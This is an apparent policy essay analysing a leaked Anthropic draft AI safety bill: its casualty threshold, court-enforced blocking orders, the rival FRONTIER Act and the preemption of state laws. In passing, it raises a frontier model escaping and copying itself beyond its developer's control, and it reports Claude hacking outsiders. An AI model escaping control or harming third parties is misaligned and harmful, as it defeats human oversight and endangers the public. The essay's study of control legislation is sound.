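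A cruder version of the objection is that the draft put a price on lives. Tech Times UK reports critics who said it would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. Neely (2026) points out in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that a threshold for one power "is not a declaration that smaller harms are acceptable". Laws often reserve their most drastic remedy for the largest harms and deal with the others by different means. Cimino similarly said that the threshold would not absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public.

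Liability works well for harms somewhat below the threshold. If a model contributes to 40 deaths, the families can sue and a company the size of Anthropic can pay, which gives the company a reason to prevent the deaths. But liability works poorly for the largest harms, because no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, and a company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. This is an argument for having some threshold, with lawsuits below it and a power to intervene above it.

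The other half of Cimino's reply, that export controls and national security powers would survive, is weaker. The draft would have barred every other federal agency from suspending a model, and Hashim reports that it was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from doing so on catastrophic-risk grounds. If a model were likely to kill 40 people, the remaining remedies might all have been available only after the deaths.

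Cimino's own comparison also suggests the threshold was too high. He wrote that a court should be able to act quickly in an emergency, as it can over urgent dangers at work. Federal workplace safety law requires the danger to be imminent, but it sets no minimum number of workers at risk. An inspector who finds a trench about to collapse on one person can ask the Labor Department to go to court. Closing a trench is much cheaper than withdrawing an AI model, so the two thresholds need not match. Still, the comparison supports keeping the draft's strict standard for how imminent the harm must be and lowering its threshold for how large.

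For the largest dangers, though, a lower number would change almost nothing. An engineered pandemic would exceed a threshold of 10, 50 or 5,000 casualties, and so would a model that escaped and attacked power grids. The obstacle is the requirement that the danger be imminent. Mowshowitz objects that workplace and chemical hazards are ordinary dangers whose harms can be weighed against benefits, whereas mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, for example if they lead to permanent loss of control over the future.

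While a model is still on its developer's servers, experts may disagree about whether it could escape, and a court could well find that an escape is not imminent. Once the model has copied itself to computers elsewhere, the danger is obvious, but an order telling the developer to stop using the model does not affect the copies. The time for a blocking order lies between these two points and may last only hours. Publishing a model's weights creates a similar difficulty because the developer cannot take them back. The order has to come before publication, when no particular attacker yet exists.

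A court could avoid this result by treating a danger as imminent when the last good chance to prevent it is about to pass. Then the planned release of a dangerous model would itself make the risk imminent. That reading is sensible, but the draft's reported wording does not require it, and a company fighting an order would argue for a narrower one. Neely lists the meaning of "imminent" among the details on which the bill "will be won or lost".

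One reason to want a limit of this kind is that almost any capable model might foreseeably contribute to a disaster one day, so a test based on foreseeability alone would let officials stop any model they liked. A hurried government decision had already effectively shut down two of Anthropic's models that summer. But Anthropic could have used "material" from SB 53 or "unreasonable" from SB 1047, which also exclude remote and speculative dangers without requiring the government to wait until harm is close.

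Anthropic had also favored acting late in 2024, when it asked California to change SB 1047 by "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", in a letter quoted by commenters on the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*. It wanted the state to punish companies that caused catastrophes but let companies choose their own precautions. Anthropic argued that such catastrophes were still hypothetical and that best practices were still developing. By 2026 it had moved some way from this position, since a blocking order is enforcement before harm, though the imminence condition would have limited such orders to shortly before the harm.

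Neely's other complaint is about who chose the threshold. He credits Anthropic for proposing a test that a court can enforce, which he considers far more useful than voluntary principles, but he warns that a regulated company tends to propose a standard it can meet. This complaint doesn't apply to the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, which elected legislatures in two states had adopted before Anthropic used them. It does apply to Anthropic's changes. The company made a reporting threshold a condition for stopping a model, replaced "material" with "imminent", and dropped several causes from the list. Each change made a blocking order harder to get, and Anthropic's models would have been among those that an order could stop.

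Cimino thought a re-evaluation was probably due, but somebody would have to carry it out. Even SB 53's yearly review covers only the definitions of which models and developers the law applies to, not the casualty figure. His statement also did not mention the word "imminent". If Anthropic lowered 50 to 10 but kept that word, Commerce could act against more of the medium-sized dangers, such as the attack on the hospital network, but would be no better able to act against the pathogen.

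## How hard would it have been for the government to block a model?

Even if the threshold had been met, Anthropic's draft would have kept the model in use until a federal judge agreed with Commerce. The FRONTIER Act would let the department stop the model first and defend its decision afterwards. In June 2026, without either law, the government had already taken two of Anthropic's own models out of use by sending a letter.

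### From a finding to an order

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model already on sale can break into the control systems of water plants, and that users can easily get around its safeguards. If the evaluator finishes its assessment on a Monday, it has until Thursday to tell Commerce. The report does not block the model, and Commerce cannot block it alone. The journalist 陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, described the route to an order as narrow, long and highly procedural.

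Commerce would next have had to build its own case, because according to Hashim, its petition had to explain in detail why the model was dangerous, separately from anything the evaluator had said. The evaluator would have spent weeks inside the lab, but Commerce would have had no comparable access. Its own experts would probably have had to repeat the most important tests, using whatever the company agreed to provide.

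The petition would then have gone to a judge in Washington, who would have had to decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Courts reviewing an agency's technical decisions often defer, asking only whether the decision was reasonable. Under the draft, the judge would have decided afresh whether the model could break into a water plant, how weak its safeguards were, and whether an attack was imminent. The company's engineers, who know the model best, would have given evidence against the government.

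An agency that asks a court for an order, instead of issuing one itself, normally has to prove its case like anyone else who sues. It is harder to see why the evaluators' findings should have carried no special weight, because Anthropic's whole proposal relied on them. In June, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model that presents unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment", according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*. Cimino's October statement also described Commerce going to court "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment".

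The draft's weak rules on evaluators may explain this. A judge has little reason to defer to a body that certified itself. If the draft had required evaluators to be licensed, Congress could have told courts to presume that their findings were correct unless the company disproved them. The judge would still have decided the case, but Commerce would have begun with a presumption in its favour.

The model would have stayed on sale throughout. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order sometimes granted before the other side can reply, and a judge might have issued one here. But the judge would have had to assess a technical dispute within hours, with no instruction to trust anyone's expertise.

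### The harms the judge had to consider

Even if the government had proved the danger, the judge might not have ordered the model blocked, because the draft also required the judge to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider anything in favor of blocking the model, such as the harm to the public if it stayed available.

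Commerce would have had to prove that harm to meet the threshold, so the judge might already know about it. But the threshold is a yes-or-no test, and a danger to 60 people would meet it just as a danger to 60,000 would. The size of the danger matters most when the judge compares it with the cost of blocking, and for that comparison the draft mentioned only the cost.

In the water plant case, suppose an attack would seriously injure about 80 people, while an order blocking the model would cut off 20 million users, including hospitals that rely on it. A judge might reasonably hesitate. The judge should not hesitate if the attack could poison 50,000 people, but the company's lawyers could argue in both cases that Congress had listed the harms it wanted courts to consider and had left out the harm of not blocking a model.

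Many judges would probably reject that argument, since federal courts normally weigh the harm to both sides and the public interest before granting an injunction. One more sentence in the bill could fix the flaw Calvin had found, but until someone added it, the flaw would have helped only the companies.

### Harder than under existing law?

Calvin's larger claim was that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is today. This is doubtful for a danger that is both very large and imminent, because existing federal law has no procedure designed for blocking AI models, and the draft would have created one.

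The claim is more convincing for dangers that are very large but not yet imminent. Today a state could pass a law against them or ask a court to step in, although it is uncertain how such a lawsuit would go. The draft was written to stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risks, and its own procedure would have been available only once the danger was imminent. Until then, there might have been no court that could act.

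The government already had a much faster method than going to court. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with additional safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that Anthropic would need US approval before foreign nationals could use either model. Export controls usually govern the transfer of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Government called it unprecedented to apply them to the mere use of a model.

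The restriction applied only to foreigners, but it covered them wherever they were, in theory including Anthropic's own foreign employees, as the Cato Institute (2026) noted. In response, Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* said this seemed to be the only way to comply, and suggested that it may have been what the government wanted. No judge had heard any evidence when the models went offline.

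The evidence was also open to dispute. Amazon researchers had found that the model could give users information about security weaknesses in websites. Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, told the *Wall Street Journal* that such information is far more useful to defenders than to attackers. Anthropic's draft would have required Commerce to answer her argument before the order took effect. Commerce would probably have lost, because the ability to find weaknesses in websites falls far short of an imminent attack that would seriously injure more than 50 people.

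People drew very different lessons from the shutdown:

- Anthropic wrote afterwards that the government should block models only through a fair and transparent evaluation process, according to WIRED. The company's draft can be read as an attempt to guarantee one.
- Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who both work on technology policy, concluded that the power itself was the problem. In a post quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, they warned that arbitrary and unexplained export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models".
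- Mowshowitz thought the government had shown that it can already take a model down first and argue later. He called the way it did so terrible, and said it had permanently damaged relations with allies and the reliability of American technology. He wanted a formal version of the same power, which companies could quickly challenge in court.

Mowshowitz's reading fits the events best. The June directive showed that officials who want to stop a model will find some legal basis, even an untested one. If Congress creates a slow official procedure but leaves a faster unofficial one in place, a worried government will use the faster one.

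### Laws that let the government act sooner

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary the kind of power that Mowshowitz wanted. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material. The risk therefore has to exist now, but the disaster does not have to be close. For example, a 2% chance that terrorists will use a model to engineer a deadly pathogen within five years could qualify once they had access to the model.

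After the evaluator in the water plant case alerted the Secretary, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without the full written finding that a final order requires. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to allow it. The order would take effect when the company received it, perhaps the same day.

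The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce would have to hold one and rule within 30 days of the request. Commerce would have to share the information it had relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

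An order could also be narrower than a full shutdown. The Secretary could restrict particular users, uses or means of access, or let the model keep running if the company added specified safeguards. In the water plant case, the company might have to switch off the model's ability to operate other computers while leaving it available for writing and research. Any order would have to say what the company must do to get it lifted. A company that ignored an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

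The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill from July 2026, would also have an agency act before the courts. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. It would also require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models, without which an order would be of little use.

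Cimino's own comparison was with the laws on urgent dangers at work and from chemicals. In both areas, an agency has to ask a judge, as Commerce would have had to under the draft. The Occupational Safety and Health Act covers dangers at work, and the Toxic Substances Control Act covers chemicals. But these laws make the agency's task easier in ways that the draft, as reported, did not:

| | Who can stop the danger | What the government must show | How fast an order can take effect |
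|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A judge, at Commerce's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the threshold, with no deference to Commerce or evaluators | When the judge grants it |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | At first, a preliminary determination of a present or impending catastrophic risk | When the company receives it |
| Workplace safety law | A judge, at the Labor Department's request | A danger likely to cause death or serious harm before normal enforcement could remove it | At once, for up to five days, without hearing the employer |
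| Chemical safety law | A judge, at the Environmental Protection Agency's request | An imminent and unreasonable risk of serious or widespread injury | When the judge grants it, including as temporary relief |

Workplace law expressly allows a judge to issue an order before the employer has been heard. Mowshowitz pointed this out in reply to Cimino, and argued that it means removing the danger first and arguing later, with the judge's signature as a "fig leaf". He understates the judge's role, since the judge can refuse to sign and the emergency order expires within days. But he is right that Cimino's example supports acting before a full hearing.

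Chemical law differs even more from the draft, because a court deciding whether a chemical is imminently hazardous must ignore costs and other factors unrelated to the risk. The draft required the judge to consider the costs of blocking a model, and the reported text didn't mention the harm that waiting could cause.

Both laws also define harm as "imminent" if it is likely to come before the government's slower procedures could prevent it. The draft gave Commerce no power to make rules about what counts as a safe model, so the slower alternative to a blocking order would often have been a new act of Congress. Almost any serious danger from AI could arrive before Congress acted. If Anthropic had borrowed the definition along with the comparison to these laws, the requirement of imminence would have been much easier to meet.

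### Speed against abuse

Mowshowitz argues for blocking first mainly because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. If Commerce wrongly blocks a model for two weeks, the company loses two weeks of sales and its customers have to manage without the model. But a model that Commerce wrongly leaves available for those two weeks may have helped someone release a pathogen or copied itself to computers that its developer does not control. Even if nine out of ten two-week provisional orders were mistaken, companies would lose 18 weeks of sales in total, which could be worth it if the tenth prevented a pandemic.

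That calculation assumes that officials make honest mistakes. Cimino wanted courts to apply a meaningful standard because officials might also abuse the power. Better evidence would not dissuade an official who wants to punish a company. The harm would also go beyond lost sales, because companies might start adjusting their products and public statements to please the official.

Anthropic had good reason to worry. Just Security, a legal analysis site, found it unclear why the June order applied to Anthropic's models and not to those of other American companies. Some people suspected it was connected to the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

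The FRONTIER Act would have prevented some of what happened in June. Lutnick would have had to state a preliminary basis for his order and send it to Congress within three days. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing, with the burden of proof on Commerce. Any federal official, "including the President", could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act, and a company could sue over an order that bypassed it. An administration could still try to avoid the Act by giving another reason for the restriction, such as espionage.

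But the FRONTIER Act's protections are weaker than its supporters might like. The Secretary issues the order, and an officer chosen by the Secretary may run the hearing. No court may review a provisional order until Commerce has issued a final one, except to hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order expire without replacing it, the company might never get a court ruling on whether the order was justified. The Secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, but 45 days under it could do lasting damage to a company about to launch a product or sell its shares. Even after a final order, a court could intervene only if the decision was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion.

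Threats are even harder to control, as Mowshowitz acknowledged. An official might privately tell a company to change a model or face an order, and if the company gave in, there would be no order to challenge. Anthropic's design offers real protection against this, because an official who must first convince a judge has less power to threaten.

Yet the draft's protection had a large gap, because it barred only agencies other than Commerce from suspending a model, and the June directive had come from Commerce. Cimino's assurance that export controls would survive was meant to show that officials could still act in an emergency. But if those controls survived, Commerce might have been able to repeat what it did in June without going to court under the new law. The draft would have placed its strictest limits on the open procedure and left in place the secretive one that had harmed Anthropic.

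Anthropic also appears to have resisted giving Commerce a stronger role in a separate Senate bill. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relayed a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that the company had objected to an "ongoing injunction power" for the department. Punchbowl relied on unnamed sources, and the phrase could describe several powers. Still, the report suggests that the limits in the leaked draft were deliberate.

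A bill could protect companies from abuse without making the government wait for a full trial. Commerce could ask a judge for an order lasting five or ten days, supported by a licensed evaluator's finding and a sworn statement from the department's experts. The judge would decide only whether there was good reason to believe the model was dangerous, and could reject a request that was obviously political. To keep the model offline any longer, Commerce would have to prove its case at a hearing where the company could answer. This would take perhaps a day longer than the FRONTIER Act's process, but the Secretary would need a judge's approval from the start. Cimino had accepted that the government must be able to use its power in a real emergency, and an order of this kind would have made that easier.

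## Which state laws would the draft have overridden?

Besides limiting federal officials, Anthropic's draft would have overridden state rules on how frontier developers disclose risks, undergo outside evaluation and report incidents. The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws on these subjects by October 2026. The draft would have left most other state AI law alone.

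### Floors and ceilings

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can say in a law which state rules it overrides. If the law doesn't say, courts may still strike down a state rule, for example because nobody could obey both laws, or because Congress has regulated the subject so fully that it left no room for state rules.

A federal law can also set a floor and let states go further. The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and most states now require more. Federal safety law for high-risk medical devices is a ceiling. The maker of a new heart valve needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and no state may then add safety requirements.

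Anthropic's draft would have barred states from setting stricter requirements than its own on the subjects it covered. For example, it required an outside evaluation every 180 days, or about twice a year, so a state could not have required three a year.

### What the states would have lost and kept

Hashim names three laws the draft would have displaced: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They have a lot in common. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus among state bills, centered on requiring companies to write and publish safety frameworks. The federal discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June also closely tracked all three state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

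Anthropic's draft also required safety frameworks and transparency reports, so it would have replaced much of the states' public disclosure law with similar federal rules. The main change would have been in who could enforce them. California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks SB 53, but under the draft the federal government would have taken over enforcement.

The draft might have slowed incident reporting. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days. Anthropic's June framework also proposed 15 days. If the finished bill had used that figure, it would have replaced New York's deadline with one five times as long.

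On outside evaluation, the draft would mostly have overridden laws that states had not yet passed. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate that would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI about the proposal, as the headline indicates, but its own draft would have overridden such a law and required less frequent evaluation instead.

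Stanciuc says the draft protected state laws on child safety and civil rights. In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Cimino added whistleblower laws and the common law on liability, the court-made rules that let injured people sue for negligence.

| State rules on | Under the draft | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Overridden | SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework |
| Outside evaluation | Overridden | The Massachusetts proposal for an evaluation every four months |
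| Incident reporting | Overridden | New York's 72-hour deadline |
| Suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overridden | A state court order taking a model offline |
| Child safety | Kept | Limits on what chatbots may say to children |
| Civil rights | Kept | A ban on hiring software that discriminates by race |
| Whistleblowers | Kept | SB 53's protection for lab employees who report dangers |
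| Liability | Kept | A negligence lawsuit after a disaster |

SB 53 appears on both sides of the table because the draft would probably have overridden only parts of it. California's labs would no longer have been accountable to the state for their safety frameworks, but their employees could still have relied on the state's whistleblower protections.

Keeping liability in place mattered a great deal. Cimino cited medical devices as a precedent for preemption, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval of a device also blocks many lawsuits by injured patients. Anthropic did not ask for the same protection, though it would have been worth far more to the company than relief from some paperwork.

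### The clause on suspending a model

Hashim found the draft's preemption mostly similar to the FRONTIER Act's, except for a clause written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. For instance, a legislature could not have banned models that fail a test for biological weapons skills, and a judge could not have taken a model offline because it might help someone cause a disaster.

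This clause fits awkwardly with the promise to preserve liability. Courts can normally award damages for past harm and also order a defendant to stop causing more, but the draft would have prevented state courts from issuing such orders in the cases where they mattered most. Suppose criminals used a model to shut down a hospital network in Ohio, and patients died. Their families could still have sued the developer for negligence and won damages. But if they had also asked the judge to keep the model offline until the developer fixed it, because the next attack might kill hundreds, the developer could have replied that only a federal court could do that, and only at Commerce's request.

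States would have lost little immediately, because neither California's SB 53 nor New York's amended RAISE Act lets the state halt a model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the later compromise removed that rule. The clause was therefore aimed mainly at lawsuits and future statutes, and Hashim wrote that stronger state laws were imminent.

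A reasonable argument for such a clause is that a model is one product with users in every state, so an order from one judge could disrupt it for everybody. The June export restrictions covered only foreigners, but Anthropic took two models offline for all users. A company can block users by location more easily than by nationality, though not perfectly, and it might still decide that withdrawing a model everywhere was the safest way to obey. People in Texas would then lose a service because of a decision by a court in Ohio, whose judges they have no say in choosing.

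But this argument for giving the federal government the emergency power depends on that power being usable. The draft would have removed the states' way of getting an order and left the federal government only a very narrow one.

### Anthropic's earlier conditions

In 2025 Anthropic opposed a much broader attempt to override state law. The House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into its budget bill. On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee released a different version, which used federal funding to pressure states, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025). The group warned that the moratorium could eliminate many state protections without any federal replacement.

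That same day, the *New York Times* published an essay by Amodei opposing the ten-year freeze. He asked Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies instead, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill.

The moratorium would have overridden state laws without replacing them, whereas Anthropic's leaked draft at least offered a federal law in exchange. A company could therefore oppose the moratorium and still write the draft without contradicting itself. Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passes "a very strong federal standard".

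In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic said that Congress should leave state law alone unless it enacted a rigorous federal system that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, Congress should override state law only on functions it had expressly taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risks, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting. Courts should resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states, and obeying the federal law should not give a company immunity from lawsuits. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary published with the framework, said that preemption should be "surgical".

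The draft's preemption was fairly narrow. It mostly covered three subjects, preserved lawsuits and, according to Cimino, favoured the states wherever the wording was ambiguous. The clause on suspending models is harder to reconcile with the framework, which did not list stopping models among the functions Congress might take over, though its list gave only examples.

The draft failed the condition on strength because it left out the licensing, rating and random assignment of evaluators that Anthropic had suggested in June. Anthropic had offered these only as options, but they were the strongest ones, so without them the draft could not meet or exceed the framework's strongest measures. Mowshowitz also judged that the draft failed Cimino's version of the condition, writing that it "was not a 'very strong federal standard.'"

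Evaluator licensing is the clearest example of the problem. The framework accepted that Congress might take over licensing from the states, but the draft would have overridden state rules on outside evaluation without creating a federal licence. A state worried about evaluators who certify themselves probably could not have licensed them, nor could Commerce.

### Could only Congress have strengthened the rules?

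Critics' main fear was that the draft would freeze AI safety law. Commerce would have had no rulemaking power to make up for what the states lost, so, as Hashim put it, "the only route to stronger rules is congressional action."

Evaluators might find that they need a lab's training records to judge a new kind of model, and some labs might refuse to share them. If federal law had overridden California's rules on evaluation, the state could no longer require access. The Commerce Department could not require it either, so a lab could keep refusing until Congress changed the law.

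Lawsuits could also have raised standards, because a jury that found a lab negligent for ignoring a well-known safety method would give other labs a reason to adopt it. But that would usually happen only after people had been hurt.

So the outcome would have depended largely on how quickly Congress could act. Its record on technical safety law is poor. It took 40 years to overhaul the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, although critics had complained for decades that the law was too weak to control dangerous chemicals. The states have been much quicker on AI. California enacted SB 53 a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York followed within three months. By June 2026, Illinois's legislature had also passed SB 315, while Congress had passed no comparable law.

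Cimino's own precedents also count against the draft. He described preemption as common in American law and cited nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. In both fields, states gave up power to a federal agency that must approve the plant or product in advance and can tighten its rules without a new act of Congress when engineers or doctors find a new danger. Under Anthropic's draft, states would have given up power to a department that could not respond to new dangers.

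An expiry date would have reduced the risk. The June discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress then did nothing, the states would get their powers back, so members who wanted national rules would have to keep them good enough to renew. Hashim's account of Anthropic's draft mentions no such date. If it had none, the same national rules would have stayed in place indefinitely unless Congress acted.

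The June draft covered more subjects than Anthropic's. IAPP's *A view from DC* said it would have overridden state laws aimed at the development of AI models, but appeared to leave states free to regulate how people use them. The overridden laws would have included a California law requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), who later criticised Anthropic's rules for evaluators, called the House proposal the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good as written.

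### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption want to spare companies from following 50 different sets of rules. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Peters, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, praised the bill for offering clear, uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state" patchwork. Even similar laws can cause trouble when their details differ. A company that discovers an incident may have three days to report it to New York and 15 to California, under slightly different definitions. Its staff would have to work out several sets of legal duties when they most need to be fixing the problem.

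This burden is modest so far for frontier developers. Only a handful of companies are large enough to be covered, they can all afford lawyers, and New York copied much of its law from California's. A company can often satisfy several states by following the strictest rule. The burden would grow if state rules began to conflict, for instance if one state required a company to publish test results that another required it to keep secret. Congress could override the conflicting rules and still let states set stricter ones.

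A better argument for a national standard is that the federal government has information and expertise that states lack. Judging whether a model could help build a biological weapon may require classified knowledge, and few states could recruit enough specialists to do it well. Having 50 state offices repeat the same tests would also be wasteful. These are reasons for a strong federal regulator, which the FRONTIER Act would come closer to creating than Anthropic's draft would.

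Cimino also gave a political reason, writing that some members of Congress "have deep reservations" about passing any AI law that does not limit regulation at the state or federal level. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to recommend legislation that would override state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, and a draft framework followed in March, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. A bill without preemption would have risked losing Republican votes and the president's signature.

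But preemption also loses votes. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", and the Washington Examiner reported that some grassroots activists on the left and right wanted far-reaching state rules. Roll Call noted that Trahan had faced significant pushback over the three-year provision. Nearly every senator voted against the 2025 moratorium, though many may have objected to its length or to the lack of a federal standard.

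The need to win over reluctant members also does not explain the draft's weak safety rules. Cimino described preemption as a "trade" for national rules stronger and broader than the states could achieve. Obernolte had made such a trade. He and other Republicans were sponsoring a bill that combined similar preemption with licensed evaluators and a regulator that could update its rules. That bill was still in committee, and nobody knew whether it could pass, but Anthropic still had little reason to start by proposing weaker safety rules in exchange for preemption.

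### What Cimino said Anthropic would rewrite

Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to match the June framework. He gave two examples of areas where the new text would make the states' role clearer. In December Amodei also called the wording too broad, EconoTimes reported, and he later backed a federal floor.

One subject was standards for independent evaluators. If states could exceed the federal standards, those standards would become a minimum instead of a maximum, and Massachusetts could require its evaluation every four months.

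The other was "regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model". A state could then require companies to build and test a reliable way of switching their models off. This is useful because a company may otherwise discover in an emergency that copies of a model are running on systems it cannot quickly reach. But such a requirement would not let the state order a company to switch a model off. Cimino did not say that Anthropic would drop the clause preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model, which was the draft's clearest departure from the FRONTIER Act on preemption.

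## Which mistakes did Amodei admit, and which charges did he reject?

Cimino's promised rewrite of the preemption clause dealt with part of the last item on Calvin's list. Eight others remained, and most had nothing to do with legislation. Mowshowitz sums up Calvin's question as "what even is Anthropic?", and on 21 October Amodei tried to answer both that question and the individual charges. He conceded three of the nine items, defended two and treated the other four as ordinary business. On 7 December he made a second admission, which concerned only the draft.

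### The list and the answers

Calvin confined himself to the past year. He began with Anthropic's spending and ended with its dealings with Washington:

| | Calvin's item | Amodei's answer on 21 October |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An in-house team to design chips | Ordinary business |
| 2 | Deals for $500 billion in computing power | Ordinary business |
| 3 | Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business |
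| 4 | Massive use of computing power inside the company to speed up AI research | Ordinary business |
| 5 | Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic's own policy on severe risks from its models), which dropped promises to slow or stop alone | Defended as necessary flexibility |
| 6 | A separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with nothing binding on models in use inside the company | Defended as necessary flexibility |
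| 7 | A letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for Claude's hacking of outsiders | Conceded |
| 8 | The comment "you can't do safety from second place" | Conceded |
| 9 | The draft bill, for overriding state law and making it very hard for the government to block a model | Conceded |

No item went wholly unanswered, but one short reply had to serve for the first four.

### Ordinary business

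The facts behind those four items come mostly from Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) reported on 5 August that the company had confirmed it planned to design a chip. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's models supplied the ratings, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but lenient grading would not easily explain such a steep rise.

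Calvin's $500 billion figure turned out to be low. Eight days after Amodei's reply, Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's stock market filing described about $800 billion in contracts for AI chips. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026, mostly for research and development. An estimated less than a third of that, or under $3 billion, went to serving Claude's customers.

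This only partly supports Calvin's fourth item. Research and development at an AI company includes training the next model and testing it for dangers, as well as using Claude to make researchers faster, so the total is an upper limit on the spending Calvin had in mind.

Amodei's first defence, that all this is normal for a company at the frontier, works well for chips and computing power. Google has designed its own AI chips for more than a decade, and every leading lab signs enormous contracts for capacity. A company that believes it must have some of the best models to influence other labs can hardly refuse to buy what it needs to train them. Calvin could reply that this supports his point that Anthropic looks like any other lab, but the purchases didn't break any promise Anthropic had made.

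The defence that a practice is ordinary is weaker for automated research, which Anthropic's June framework had listed among the dangers that developers should test for. Automated research may well be ordinary among Anthropic's rivals, but Anthropic wanted a law about it because ordinary competitive behaviour might not be safe.

Amodei's second defence was that the four items came before the call to pace the frontier. If he meant his own September essay, the record supports him: the chip announcement came in August, the 26% describes August, and the $8.9 billion covers January to June. These dates can show that he didn't call for a slowdown and then order an acceleration, but they can't show that the company slowed down, because contracts and research programmes continue after they start. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*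 (2026) reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before.

Amodei has a better argument, that one lab slowing down alone would mostly hand the lead to others. A government can propose disarmament talks and keep its weapons until its rivals sign without being a hypocrite. By this argument, he doesn't need to excuse items 1 to 4 by their timing, though defending them depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic's place at the frontier makes the whole industry safer.

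### The two policy changes

Amodei did not deny that Anthropic had loosened its own rules, but he argued that it needed the flexibility. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an earlier essay by Mowshowitz, the main change was that Anthropic no longer promised to hold back a potentially unsafe model if another company had already released one. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so the revision broke no rule.

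Calvin's sixth item, which is easier to overlook, concerns Anthropic's two safety documents. If regulators can hold the company only to the weaker one, it can depart from the stronger one without legal penalty. Calvin complained in particular that the compliance framework had no binding provisions on internal deployment, meaning the company's own use of its models. Much of the activity in items 3 and 4 happens in internal deployment, so the sixth item adds to the concern about automated research. A general answer about flexibility leaves open how much of it Anthropic needs when using its own models.

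Neither item belongs among Amodei's admissions. He accepted that the changes had happened and thought they were right.

### What "I take responsibility" covers

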